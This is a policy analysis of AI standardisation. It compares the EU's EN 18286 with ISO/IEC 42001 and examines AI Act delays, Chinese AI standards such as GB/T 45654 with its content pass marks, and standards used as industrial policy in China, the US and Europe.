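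The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents and to have a procedure for communicating with authorities. Naderi and colleagues find no counterpart to either in ISO/IEC 42001. The gap is less clear for post-market monitoring, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to evaluate its performance. But a company can review how well its management system works without learning how the tool behaves at a customer's office. EN 18286 requires the hiring tool's provider to monitor the product itself. The provider might, for example, collect shortlisting rates from employers to see whether a gap between men and women develops over time.

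Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the management clauses of EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 as high for scope, documentation, leadership, planning, support, performance evaluation and improvement. This is as one would expect, because EN 18286 takes many of its definitions, such as "competence" and "corrective action", from the template that ISO uses for all its management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. A company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system already has a policy, trained staff, controlled documents and internal reviews, and it can extend these to cover the Act's requirements without building a second management system.

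These shared clauses also fit awkwardly into the European system. In its checklist, the Commission calls for requirements on a product's design and properties and warns against requirements on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has a clause on competence and another on resources. However, the Act requires a quality management system, so the standard's drafters could hardly have left these clauses out.

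EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be. The remaining European standards are supposed to cover these subjects in more detail, but most of them are unfinished.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission first asked for all the standards by April 2025, according to the Council of the EU. None was ready by then. The Joint Research Centre had already reported that the committee was struggling to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so the Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to speed up.

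The technical boards of the two organisations met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them. A draft that then did well at the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The target for the whole set was the last quarter of 2026. However, JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a company that adopted the first version might soon have to revise its procedures to fix problems that commenters had already spotted.

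EN 18286 was further along than the others. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the standard still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July 2026 as the date of adoption. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, and announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

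The project itself took 21 months from approval to adoption, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years. The European drafters had an advantage, since they could borrow from ISO/IEC 42001 and from existing quality standards such as ISO 13485 for medical devices. Still, the comparison suggests that the European route is not inherently slower, and that much of the delay came before drafting began.

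If the original date had stood, the high-risk duties would have begun ten weeks before companies could rely on even this one standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties when it entered into force on 27 July, six days before they were due to begin. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the postponement to the late standards, delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, and the higher costs that companies would face without standards or guidance.

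The 16-month postponement also increases the number of hiring tools that may stay outside the high-risk rules. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Many AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but a company with an old, stable product could benefit for years.

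Tying the law to standards that did not yet exist let a committee that works by consensus influence when an act of parliament would take effect. This is the most serious drawback of the approach. Companies that would rather not comply gain from every month of delay, and some of them may have experts on the committee. Companies that want clear rules have the opposite interest, and none of this means that anyone slowed the work deliberately.

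Nor did the postponement give the drafters much relief. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by the European Trade Union Confederation, expected that the proposal for it would not significantly affect JTC 21's work. The committee still had to deliver most of the set:

- **prEN 18228, risk management.** CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the draft that went to public enquiry in May 2026. It supports Article 9 of the Act.
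- **prEN 18229, trustworthiness.** CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft of the first part, on logging, was circulating among national bodies by July 2026. Naderi and colleagues also assign transparency and human oversight to this part, and accuracy and robustness to a second.
- **prEN 18282, cybersecurity.** National bodies had the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), by July 2026.
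- **prEN 18284, data governance.** Naderi and colleagues still listed this as a draft in July 2026. It supports Article 10.

Until the Commission cites these texts, the hiring company can obtain a presumption of conformity for its quality management system and for little else. EN 18286 requires it to have a procedure for managing data, but the company has to work out for itself what counts as suitable training data under Article 10. A 12-week enquiry that began in May 2026 would have ended in late July at the earliest, leaving about five months at most to correct the risk management draft, publish it and have the Commission assess it by the end of the year.

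### Who answers for the text

Because citation gives a standard legal effect, how a private committee writes it is a public matter. In its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not monitoring the drafting of AI standards well enough. It wanted the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the clients of its consultants and the minutes of its meetings made public. However, CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended a meeting.

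The Commission answered that it does not hold the affiliations, and that a draft is not part of EU law until the Commission cites it. It also mentioned a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure is a poor measure of influence because it counts people rather than hours of drafting, and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know about.

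Some civil society groups, however, lead parts of the standards work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. EU grants support these groups. The European consumer organisation ANEC, for example, receives an average of about €1.37 million a year for standards work on all subjects. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says that its experts contributed from the beginning and that it expects EN 18286 to strengthen safeguards against unsafe and unfair AI.

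The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied, and in November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is in clear tension with the accelerated procedure, since a small drafting group is faster partly because fewer people have a say.

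Citation makes the final text easier to obtain. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and the Commission accepts that it must disclose them. A start-up that cannot afford to buy ISO documents may therefore be able to read the European standards for free.

### The objection of double compliance

Business groups would reply that this leaves a company with two management standards when one should be enough. The hiring company may need ISO/IEC 42001 for customers in Singapore or the United States and EN 18286 for Germany. It would have to define two scopes, keep two sets of evidence and perhaps pay for two audits.

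Much of the extra work, however, comes from the Act, not the standard. Without EN 18286, the hiring company would still have to monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents, but it would have to guess how to do so in a way that satisfied 27 national authorities. If the Commission had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, the company would either have had the same duties with no standard to explain them, or have been presumed to meet duties it had never considered. The second outcome would have been cheaper only because the company could have skipped work the law requires.

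Europe also uses international standards. The Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO allows European bodies to adopt ISO standards in full, and JTC 21 does this alongside drafting its own. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* refers to the management standard as "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001", and the prefixes show that it is now a British, European and international standard. JTC 21 has also taken up ISO/IEC 24970, which according to adamleonsmith reached consensus in late 2025, when its European ballot was still a few weeks away.

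A German company can follow the same ISO/IEC 42001 as a Singaporean one, in a European edition, but it cannot use the standard to claim a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The split between Europe and the ISO/IEC system is therefore mainly about legal effect, and it barely matters for a company without high-risk systems in the EU.

EN 18286 is also easier to work with than a standard that doesn't show how it differs from the international text. Separate annexes to the European draft match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001. They disclose less than a modified adoption would have to, but they show a certified company which clauses to compare, and they would give SC 42 a starting point if it ever wanted to bring EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 closer together.

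Some of the European text could also be useful outside the EU. Naderi and colleagues assessed how well EN 18286 would serve a provider whose AI is not high-risk. About 47% of the clauses worked as written, 37% needed some reinterpretation, and 16% had no real content without the Act. The last group includes the compliance strategy, post-market monitoring and parts of the product documentation. These percentages measure the number of clauses, not the effort they require, and the last group may well include some of the most laborious. Even so, only a small part of the standard seems to depend entirely on EU law.

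The cost of a second standard falls hardest on small companies, and the 2026 regulation offers them some relief. The Act originally let microenterprises meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, and the regulation extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises. It also calls for standards that combine the AI Act with existing product laws, so that a medical device maker could follow one standard instead of separate ones for the device and the AI inside it. For such companies, the more burdensome duplication is probably within the EU's own rules, and aligning EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 would not reduce it.

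### High-risk systems and frontier models

The European standards apply to AI systems used for particular high-risk purposes, not to frontier models as such. The Commission's request for the standards leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which companies can meet through a separate code of practice.

The standards can still cover a frontier model as a component of another system. The Joint Research Centre expects them to work for any high-risk system, including one that contains a general-purpose model. If the hiring company builds its tool on another developer's large language model, it has to test how the tool ranks applicants, watch for problems after each update and manage the developer as a supplier. None of this would require it to find out whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because that has no bearing on hiring. The company would also struggle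 to test for this, since it may only have access to the model through the developer's interface.

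## The Chinese practice of borrowing the framework and writing the requirements at home

Chinese standards bodies also want their texts to fit domestic law, but they are more willing than the European Commission to start from ISO/IEC documents. They republish SC 42's management standard, reuse its process for handling risk, and send more than a hundred experts to its working groups. But when a standard sets requirements for a product, they usually write it themselves.

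National policy supports both borrowing the framework and writing the requirements at home. A 2025 action plan calls for global consensus on standards through ISO, IEC and the ITU, according to *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (2025) by SESEC, a project that European institutions fund to follow standards work in China. The main policy for domestic work is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with three other agencies. The guidelines set a target of at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, along with Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones.

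### Who writes Chinese AI standards

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) works under the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and, like ISO, leaves drafting to technical committees. The main one for AI is SAC/TC28/SC42 (SAC/SC42), which mirrors the international SC 42. In July 2025 it had 602 member companies and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Some of its experts lead the international committee's groups on data and computing methods, and had led work on six published ISO/IEC documents by December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

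TC260, SAC's cybersecurity committee, is responsible for AI security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means "safety", so TC260 writes rules about both hacking and what a chatbot may tell its users. In spring 2026 it set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

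MIIT has had its own committee, MIIT/TC01, since the end of 2024. It writes sector standards, which apply to a particular industry. Within a year it had more than 800 member organisations, and 88 of its standards had passed working group review. SESEC thinks it may compete with SAC/SC42 to shape Chinese AI standards.

The three committees' responsibilities already overlap. SAC/SC42 has published a standard for evaluating large models, and MIIT/TC01 lists the same subject among its priorities. SAC/SC42 is writing nine guidance documents on AI agents, while TC260 is preparing a mandatory safety standard for agents. TC260 has also set safety requirements for generative AI services, and SAC/SC42's group on trustworthy AI wants a risk standard on the same subject.

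The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT, runs the secretariats of both TC260 and TC28, the parent committee of SAC/SC42 (Zhu, 2024, *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*). MIIT, which created the third committee, is therefore also involved in the other two. This probably makes outright contradictions between national standards less likely, though it has not prevented duplication. Zhu describes the system as led by companies and guided by the state. Companies and research institutes do most of the drafting, while the government sets the plans and approves the results.

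### How a voluntary standard becomes a condition of market access

GB/T standards are not legally binding in themselves, but a company that ignores one may find it hard to sell its product. The most direct pressure comes from filing rules. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion has to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to its introduction, TC260's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, supports filing, testing and evaluation. Officials can therefore check a filing against the standard, and a provider that used another method would have to persuade them that it was just as good. This resembles the European presumption of conformity, except that following the standard does not legally oblige the authorities to accept the filing.

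Industry associations then build the filing rules into their own guidance. The Internet Society of China's *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南* (2025), a guide to compliance management, cites the Chinese edition of ISO 37301, an international standard for compliance management systems. It covers filing, assessment and content safety, among other topics. A company could use it to organise its work along ISO lines while meeting purely Chinese obligations.

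Pilot schemes and purchasing can have a similar effect. CESI has announced pilot assessments against GB/T 46347-2025, a standard for managing AI risk, in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) describes this as an established Chinese path from a voluntary standard to a practical requirement, and advises European companies to expect requests for such assessments from state-affiliated and large private customers. This is a forecast from a project that serves European exporters, and it cites no tender that already requires the assessment. But Chinese officials describe standards in similar terms. In Huanqiu's *事关人工智能产业标准化建设 最新指南发布!专家解读*, a news report on the 2024 guidelines, Dong Jian of CESI said standards help set the threshold for market entry and draw technical red lines.

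A text can also become legally binding in its own right. Experts working on the agent documents, which are GB/Z guidance, told SESEC that the documents might become voluntary or even mandatory standards after a pilot phase. TC260 is also preparing two standards that would be mandatory from the start. One covers chatbots that imitate human companions, and the working group's leaders expect its approval in April 2027. The other, which the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed, covers AI agents. Some participants object that the technology is immature and that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent".

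The WTO duty to build on international standards would apply to both texts. But SC 42's 2025 plan contained no agent standard, so China may well regulate agents before there is an international standard to build on.

### An identical management standard

GB/T 45081-2024, the Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001, is an identical adoption. Its foreword, in a translation by the vendor ChineseStandard.net, lists one editorial change, a shorter title to match other Chinese standards. The annexes cover the same subjects in the same order as those of the international standard. The text refers to ISO/IEC 22989:2022 for its terms rather than to a domestic vocabulary.

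China published its edition of ISO/IEC 42001 on 28 November 2024, less than a year after the original. A company that meets the original also meets the Chinese edition. The China Quality Certification Centre had already given Alibaba Cloud its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that August (CQC, 2024).

ISO/IEC 42001 was probably easy to adopt because it leaves so much open that a Chinese company can add everything domestic law requires without contradicting it. The European Commission's objection to that freedom did not arise in China because adoption gave the standard no special legal effect there.

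Such adoptions are still rare. In July 2025 SESEC reported that SAC/SC42 had adopted two key SC 42 standards, this one and one on terminology. By then China had published 83 national AI standards. SESEC may have left out less prominent adoptions, but these figures suggest that most Chinese AI standards are not republished ISO/IEC texts.

### A borrowed process for managing risk

GB/T 46347-2025, which SAC published in October 2025, shows the more common pattern. It relies on ISO/IEC 23894 to describe how an organisation manages AI risk. It also draws on the Chinese edition of ISO 31000, which is an identical adoption, and a governance framework from TC260. SESEC classes the standard as neither an adoption nor a modification of ISO/IEC 23894, so it is non-equivalent under the ISO/IEC guide.

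GB/T 46347 adds a way to grade companies. It divides risk management into planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review. An assessor scores a company on these six areas and places it on a scale from "initial" to "optimization". The standard also includes a quantitative method for rating the risk of an AI product.

Suppose the company with the hiring tool has already followed ISO/IEC 23894, found that its model ranks women too low, and retrained it. Its records of that work should be useful in a Chinese assessment because the steps are largely the same, but the company could not work out its Chinese grade from them because the international standard has no scores. SESEC also expects companies that have prepared for the EU's AI Act to find considerable overlap. The Chinese text is more familiar to them than the label "non-equivalent" suggests, but they would have to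 find the differences themselves.

SAC/SC42 is doing something similar with a standard for grading how mature a company's use of AI is. It builds on an association standard that drew on ISO/IEC 42001. Most of the companies leading the work are Chinese, including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud.

### A Chinese-led international text that China may not adopt

The plan for a national standard on generative AI risks is harder to reconcile with the expectation that international participation leads to common rules. China leads the work on ISO/IEC TS 25568, SC 42's guidance on addressing risks in generative AI. In December 2025 the trustworthy AI group of SAC/SC42 discussed a Chinese standard on the same subject. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international document and had used its framework for their draft.

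The Chinese experts did not expect to adopt the ISO text. An expert from Alibaba Cloud told the meeting that its technical specifications would probably not apply directly in China, and SESEC reports that the changes needed are likely to be too large even for a modified adoption. Most of the Chinese experts welcomed the proposal, and many wanted to publish it before the ISO/IEC document was final, so that China would have rules early and gain a first-mover advantage.

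A country that leads an international standards project still needs other countries to vote for the text, and few would support requirements drawn from Chinese content law. A Chinese-led draft is therefore likely to stay general, and the parts that matter most to Chinese regulators have to go into a national text. If China publishes first, companies will start to build their procedures around the Chinese version, which would make it harder to return to the international one later.

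### The requirements and pass marks of GB/T 45654

SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the TC260 standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets pass marks, which most ISO/IEC texts do not. It applies to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public. It would probably cover the hiring company's chatbot for job applicants but not a ranking tool that only recruiters see.

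An annex lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- **Core socialist values.** Eight types, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- **Discrimination.** Nine types, such as discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- **Commercial violations.** Five types, including breaches of intellectual property and trade secrets.
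- **Other people's rights.** Seven types, including harm to health, privacy and reputation.
- **Special services.** Two types, inaccurate and unreliable content, which matter in areas such as medical information and psychological counselling.

Providers have to check their training data as well as the model's answers. The marks are as follows:

| Subject of the check | Minimum sample | Mark |
|---|---|---|
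| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's output | Drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |

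The standard is voluntary. Its body sets the 5% and 90% thresholds as requirements, while the 96% and 98% thresholds and the minimum size of the question bank come from an annex of reference methods and so have a weaker status.

The question bank must cover every language the service supports. It needs at least 50 questions for each type of risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, and the provider must update it monthly. For filtering, the annex calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

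The standard also limits how cautious a model may be. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and those that clearly try to elicit illegal content, and it must answer everything else. Providers therefore build two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should not. The second includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and age, so a developer cannot meet the standard by making its chatbot decline every question about China.

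Other rules cover how a provider works. The person who labels a piece of training data may not also review the label. Users must have an easy way to stop the provider from training on what they type, and if the option is in a menu, it must be no more than four clicks from the main screen. A provider that uses foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the text gives no ratio.

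The 90% mark applies to a single rate for all 31 risks, so a model can meet it despite a serious weakness in one area. If 50 of a tester's 2,000 questions concern gender discrimination, a model that gives discriminatory answers to all 50 and makes no other mistakes still scores 97.5%. Providers also write their own questions, within the limits on number and coverage. If one provider scores 96% and another 92%, the first may have a safer model, or it may have asked easier questions. The Chinese text is firmer than SC 42's planned ISO/IEC 42119-8, which leaves out such numbers, but without shared questions, providers' results are not comparable.

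### GB/T 45288 and the evaluation of large models

GB/T 45288 is a series of standards on large models in general, including their capabilities. Part 1 covers general requirements, Part 2 testing, and Part 3 the maturity of a provider's service. According to CESI, it is China's first national framework for evaluating large models. Part 2 gives its date of issue as 28 February 2025. SESEC's report of publication in December 2025 looks like a mistake, because its July report already listed all three parts as published.

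SAMR's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025) describes 46 typical tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generating content. They include solving mathematical problems, explaining code, answering questions about a video and transcribing speech. A model has to pass the basic tests for its type before it takes the advanced ones. A text model, for example, has to pass tests in classifying, summarising and translating text before it takes those in mathematics or code.

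Under Part 2, the tester uses at least 200 items for each ability, runs them three times and averages the results, but there is no pass mark. Software can score the answers against a reference, trained people can rate them, or another large model can judge them, with human checks. Human raters score answers from one to five on each of eight qualities, including relevance, truthfulness and harmfulness.

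The minimum of 200 items allows only rough comparisons. If a model scores 80% on 200 independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Running the same questions three times evens out variation in the model's answers but does not help if the 200 questions happened to suit that model.

Part 2 lists no ISO or IEC documents in its references, but its methods are familiar. They include accuracy, recall and BLEU, a common score for machine translation. A foreign laboratory could reproduce most of the tests if it had the data. It would have more trouble with the harmfulness rating, which combines violence, bias and discrimination with content that conflicts with core socialist values.

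Foreign companies played a small part in writing the series. Siemens was the only one involved in Parts 1 and 2, according to SESEC, and the Chinese text of Part 2 lists Siemens (China) among more than 70 organisations. The 41 drafting organisations named in GB/T 45654 include Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no foreign company. This does not show that foreign companies were shut out, since those without a chatbot on the Chinese market had little reason to take part. Access has since widened, and the 89 members of TC260's new AI security group include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. They can comment on the next standards, but the main ones for generative AI were already in force when the group began.

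### The case for domestic requirements

Chinese standards writers argue that a standard has to work under Chinese law. Zhu notes that the five groups of risk in TC260's generative AI rules come directly from the 2023 government measures. An international standard that left out these risks would leave a provider unsure whether it had met its legal duties. The European Commission gives a similar reason for having its own quality management standard. The argument is strong for the list of risks but much weaker for the testing methods, because nothing in Chinese law depends on whether a laboratory runs a test three or five times.

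Language is a better reason to develop separate tests. Part 2 of GB/T 45288 calls for speech recognition that can cope with Mandarin speakers of different ages and accents, which an English benchmark cannot measure. A translated benchmark would also miss many of the insults and stereotypes that matter in Chinese. Different languages require different test data, but the test procedure could still be shared through ISO.

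The Chinese committees have also been fast. TC260 published a technical document on generative AI safety in February 2024, a draft national standard in May and the final version in April 2025, 14 months after the first text. SC 42's own project on testing generative AI was still at an early stage in June 2026. Even so, the Chinese specialists Zheng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) conclude in *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures* that there are clearly too few standards for generative AI, and they want the country to speed up. Moving fast has a drawback when an international committee is working on a text on the same subject, as with the planned risk standard.

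CESI's Yang Lei also wants China to depend less on foreign tests. He told the December 2025 meeting that Chinese developers had long relied on foreign chips, models and evaluation methods. He called this an "open-loop" system. In the "closed-loop" system he sees emerging, China would supply everything itself, including testing. Even before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, Huanqiu reported that experts at CNAS, the national accreditation body, were urging China to propose its own standards and schemes for assessing AI.

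A complete domestic chain would protect Chinese companies if a foreign supplier or laboratory cut them off. It would do less to persuade foreign customers, who might want a result from someone outside the system. Yang also said that Chinese general-purpose models still rely largely on high-quality foreign datasets, so the chain is incomplete.

### Political rules inside a safety test

The main objection to the Chinese texts is that they combine widely accepted safety concerns with political censorship. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, describes the 2024 draft of GB/T 45654 as mainly an effort to stop AI from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable. In CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, the translators note that a related draft counts censoring criticism of Party rule as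 part of safety.

That description fits some of the 31 risks much better than others. Harm to the national image is a political category, but discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets would appear on most lists in Europe or the United States. CSET (2025) itself calls several of the risks in TC260's earlier document internationally recognised. Even the group on core socialist values includes terrorism and pornography.

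The more practical problem is that GB/T 45654 defines only a combined pass rate. A German regulator who learned that a chatbot had passed at 93% could not tell whether the other 7% were racist answers or unwelcome remarks about Chinese history. Providers could publish a score for each type of risk, since they already need a minimum number of questions for each, and regulators abroad could then use the results on discrimination and ignore the rest. But a provider that has reached 90% has little reason to publish more than the combined rate.

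It is also uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. CSET doubts that the more demanding measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

### Late and costly texts

Some Chinese standards have been hard for outsiders to obtain. SAC issued GB/T 45654 on 25 April 2025, along with two companion standards, one on labelling data and the other on training data. TC260 did not put the text of GB/T 45654 on its website until 30 June. In December 2025, more than a month after the companion standards took effect, CSET still had not found a public copy of either final text. It sees the delays as a step back in transparency.

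However, the regulatory news service MLex had posted the final Chinese versions of SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) in May 2025. A company with a well-connected law firm could have had six months to prepare, so the delay mattered more to small developers and independent researchers than to large companies.

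ISO also charges for its standards, but a foreign company using a Chinese standard often has to pay for a translation as well. ChineseStandard.net charges $914 for an English version of GB/T 45081, whose content the company may already own as ISO/IEC 42001. CSET now offers a free English translation of GB/T 45654, dated 28 May 2026, almost seven months after the standard took effect.

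## Standards as industrial policy in China, the United States and Europe

When CESI's Yang Lei called for China to supply its own chips, models and tests, he was thinking about industry at least as much as safety. American and European officials also use standards as industrial policy, meaning government action to strengthen a country's own firms. Standards can serve this purpose even though anyone may read and follow them, because the firms that helped write them usually start ahead.

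### How a standard favours some firms

One advantage comes from interfaces, the points where products connect. Suppose the company with the hiring tool adds an AI agent that arranges interviews through each employer's calendar software. The agent and the calendar software must use the same message format. If a committee adopts the format that one large developer already uses, that developer complies on the day of publication, while its rivals have to rewrite their products. Once thousands of calendar and payroll programs use the format, a better one may not replace it, because no company gains by switching alone.

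Patents are another source of advantage. A "standard-essential" patent covers a technique that anyone following the standard must use. If its owner collects 20 cents on each of 100 million devices, it earns $20 million, mostly from competitors. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) points out that countries whose companies own more of the patented technology in a standard collect more of these royalties. The effect is strongest in chips and communications. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 contains little that can be patented.

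A domestic standard can also make compliance cheaper for local firms. A Chinese developer builds the question banks in GB/T 45654 for its main market, whereas a foreign developer has to build them for China alone. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, worry that if other countries copy such rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American developers would have to build a separate version, stay out of the market, or suppress some answers and face criticism at home.

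Finally, a country can spread its standards by exporting whole systems that use them. Wong and Fedasiuk count more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure investments and contracts by Chinese firms across 106 countries since 2017. A government that buys its network, data centre and models from one supplier may find it convenient to copy the supplier's rules too. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe the same pattern in railways, where Chinese funding packages often require Chinese standards and the buyer may then depend on Chinese companies for maintenance.

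Not all of these advantages depend on an international standard. The owner of an interface or a patent earns most when the whole world uses it, so governments have a reason to take their technology to ISO and IEC. But domestic firms have cheaper compliance only if the national rule differs from the one foreign firms already follow, which is a reason for governments to avoid international standards. Companies that export whole systems can sell them abroad without any standards committee's approval.

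### China's targets and its chip standards

In China's 2024 guidelines, MIIT and its partner agencies name "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry" as the goal. Besides setting targets for new national and international standards, they want more than 1,000 companies to help promote and apply standards by 2026. Safety and governance are one of seven parts of the planned system, and the others range from terminology and chips to consumer products and factories.

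The chip standards serve industrial policy most directly. Developers write much of their AI software for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA programming platform, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese makers such as Huawei, Enflame and Biren sell alternatives, but each has its own hardware and software. A data centre that buys from three of them may have to adapt the same model three times and struggle to train it on all the machines together. The guidelines therefore call for standards on instruction sets, common programming interfaces, and compatibility between chips and development software. If these worked, a developer could write a program once and run it on any Chinese chip, and small chipmakers would not each have to attract their own programmers.

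Some of these standards already exist, and SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) lists five national standards from the committee's chip group, including GB/T 45280-2025, which defines unified interfaces for accelerators of different types. In April 2026 more than 80 experts from 50 organisations reviewed ten more drafts. One covers training a single model on a cluster of chips from several vendors, and another covers the software that passes data between chips. Seven of the ten are GB/Z guidance documents, which SESEC takes as a sign that the industry is still experimenting.

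One of those seven drafts specifies a single way of writing parallel programs for general processors, graphics processors and dedicated AI chips. It drew overwhelmingly negative feedback because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements. It would have favoured the one or two companies closest to meeting them, so their competitors had good reason to object. The draft was still on the committee's list in April. SESEC also thinks the working groups want to claim the subject before other Chinese standards committees do, so some of the hurry has little to do with foreign competitors.

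China has moved further on chiplets, small pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine into one processor. In August 2025 it published GB/T 46280, a five-part standard for connecting them, although an industry consortium that includes Intel, AMD and Samsung already maintains a chiplet interface called UCIe. According to SESEC (2025), a speaker from SMIC, a large Chinese chip manufacturer, called for a self-reliant chiplet industry at a forum promoting the Chinese standard. Similarly, MIIT vice minister Xiong Jijun described RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use, as a key route to self-reliance in AI chips.

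### What the figure of 78 international standards counts

On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at the market regulator SAMR, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026)). Twenty-nine cover general subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and security, and the other 49, which come from 15 technical bodies, cover particular sectors. Yet in December 2025 SESEC counted only six published SC 42 documents that Chinese experts had led.

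Both figures can be right, mostly because SC 42 is only one of many ISO and IEC committees whose work touches AI. People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are Chinese-led AI standards being used abroad?", 2026) describes where the sector standards come from. Chinese experts run the secretariats of three ISO subcommittees on smart cities and hold senior posts in the IEC committee on industrial automation, which has published the first part of a series on predictive maintenance. China also proposed and now runs an ISO committee on logistics, which more than 30 countries have joined.

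Even the 29 general standards include topics outside SC 42's scope. The newspaper's examples include eye control, muscle-signal control and "affective computing", in which software infers a person's emotions. A separate ISO/IEC committee on user interfaces handles this kind of work.

The 78 also seem to include unfinished work. Among the sector examples, a standard on AI in city management, involving experts from 16 countries, and a guide to smart warehouses had only been approved as projects. Chinese totals for all subjects are just as loosely defined. A SESEC summary of official results for 2020 to 2025 reports in one passage that China led the development of 1,079 international standards and in another that it led the formulation of 532, without explaining the difference.

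The six documents were about 15% of the 40 that SC 42 had published by September 2025, which is a large share for one of 49 participating members but far from control. China has a larger share of the leadership posts, with its experts leading two of the committee's five working groups, and it has 155 expert registrations there. The figure of 78 is a fair measure of China's activity across ISO and IEC, but the six SC 42 documents are a better guide to its influence on the general rules for AI.

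Officials' claims about the use of Chinese standards also warrant some skepticism. Fan Kefeng, vice president of CESI, told People's Daily that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality and that it had become an important technical reference for complying with the EU's AI rules. European experts may well use the standard, but without a citation in the Official Journal it carries no presumption of conformity.

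Another CESI expert, Jia Yijun, said Chinese developers could directly use the Chinese-led ISO/IEC guidance on generative AI risks when they develop products, review content and manage compliance. Chinese experts voiced doubts about this in December 2025, so developers may borrow only the guidance's process for handling risk.

### Translations and agreements with other countries

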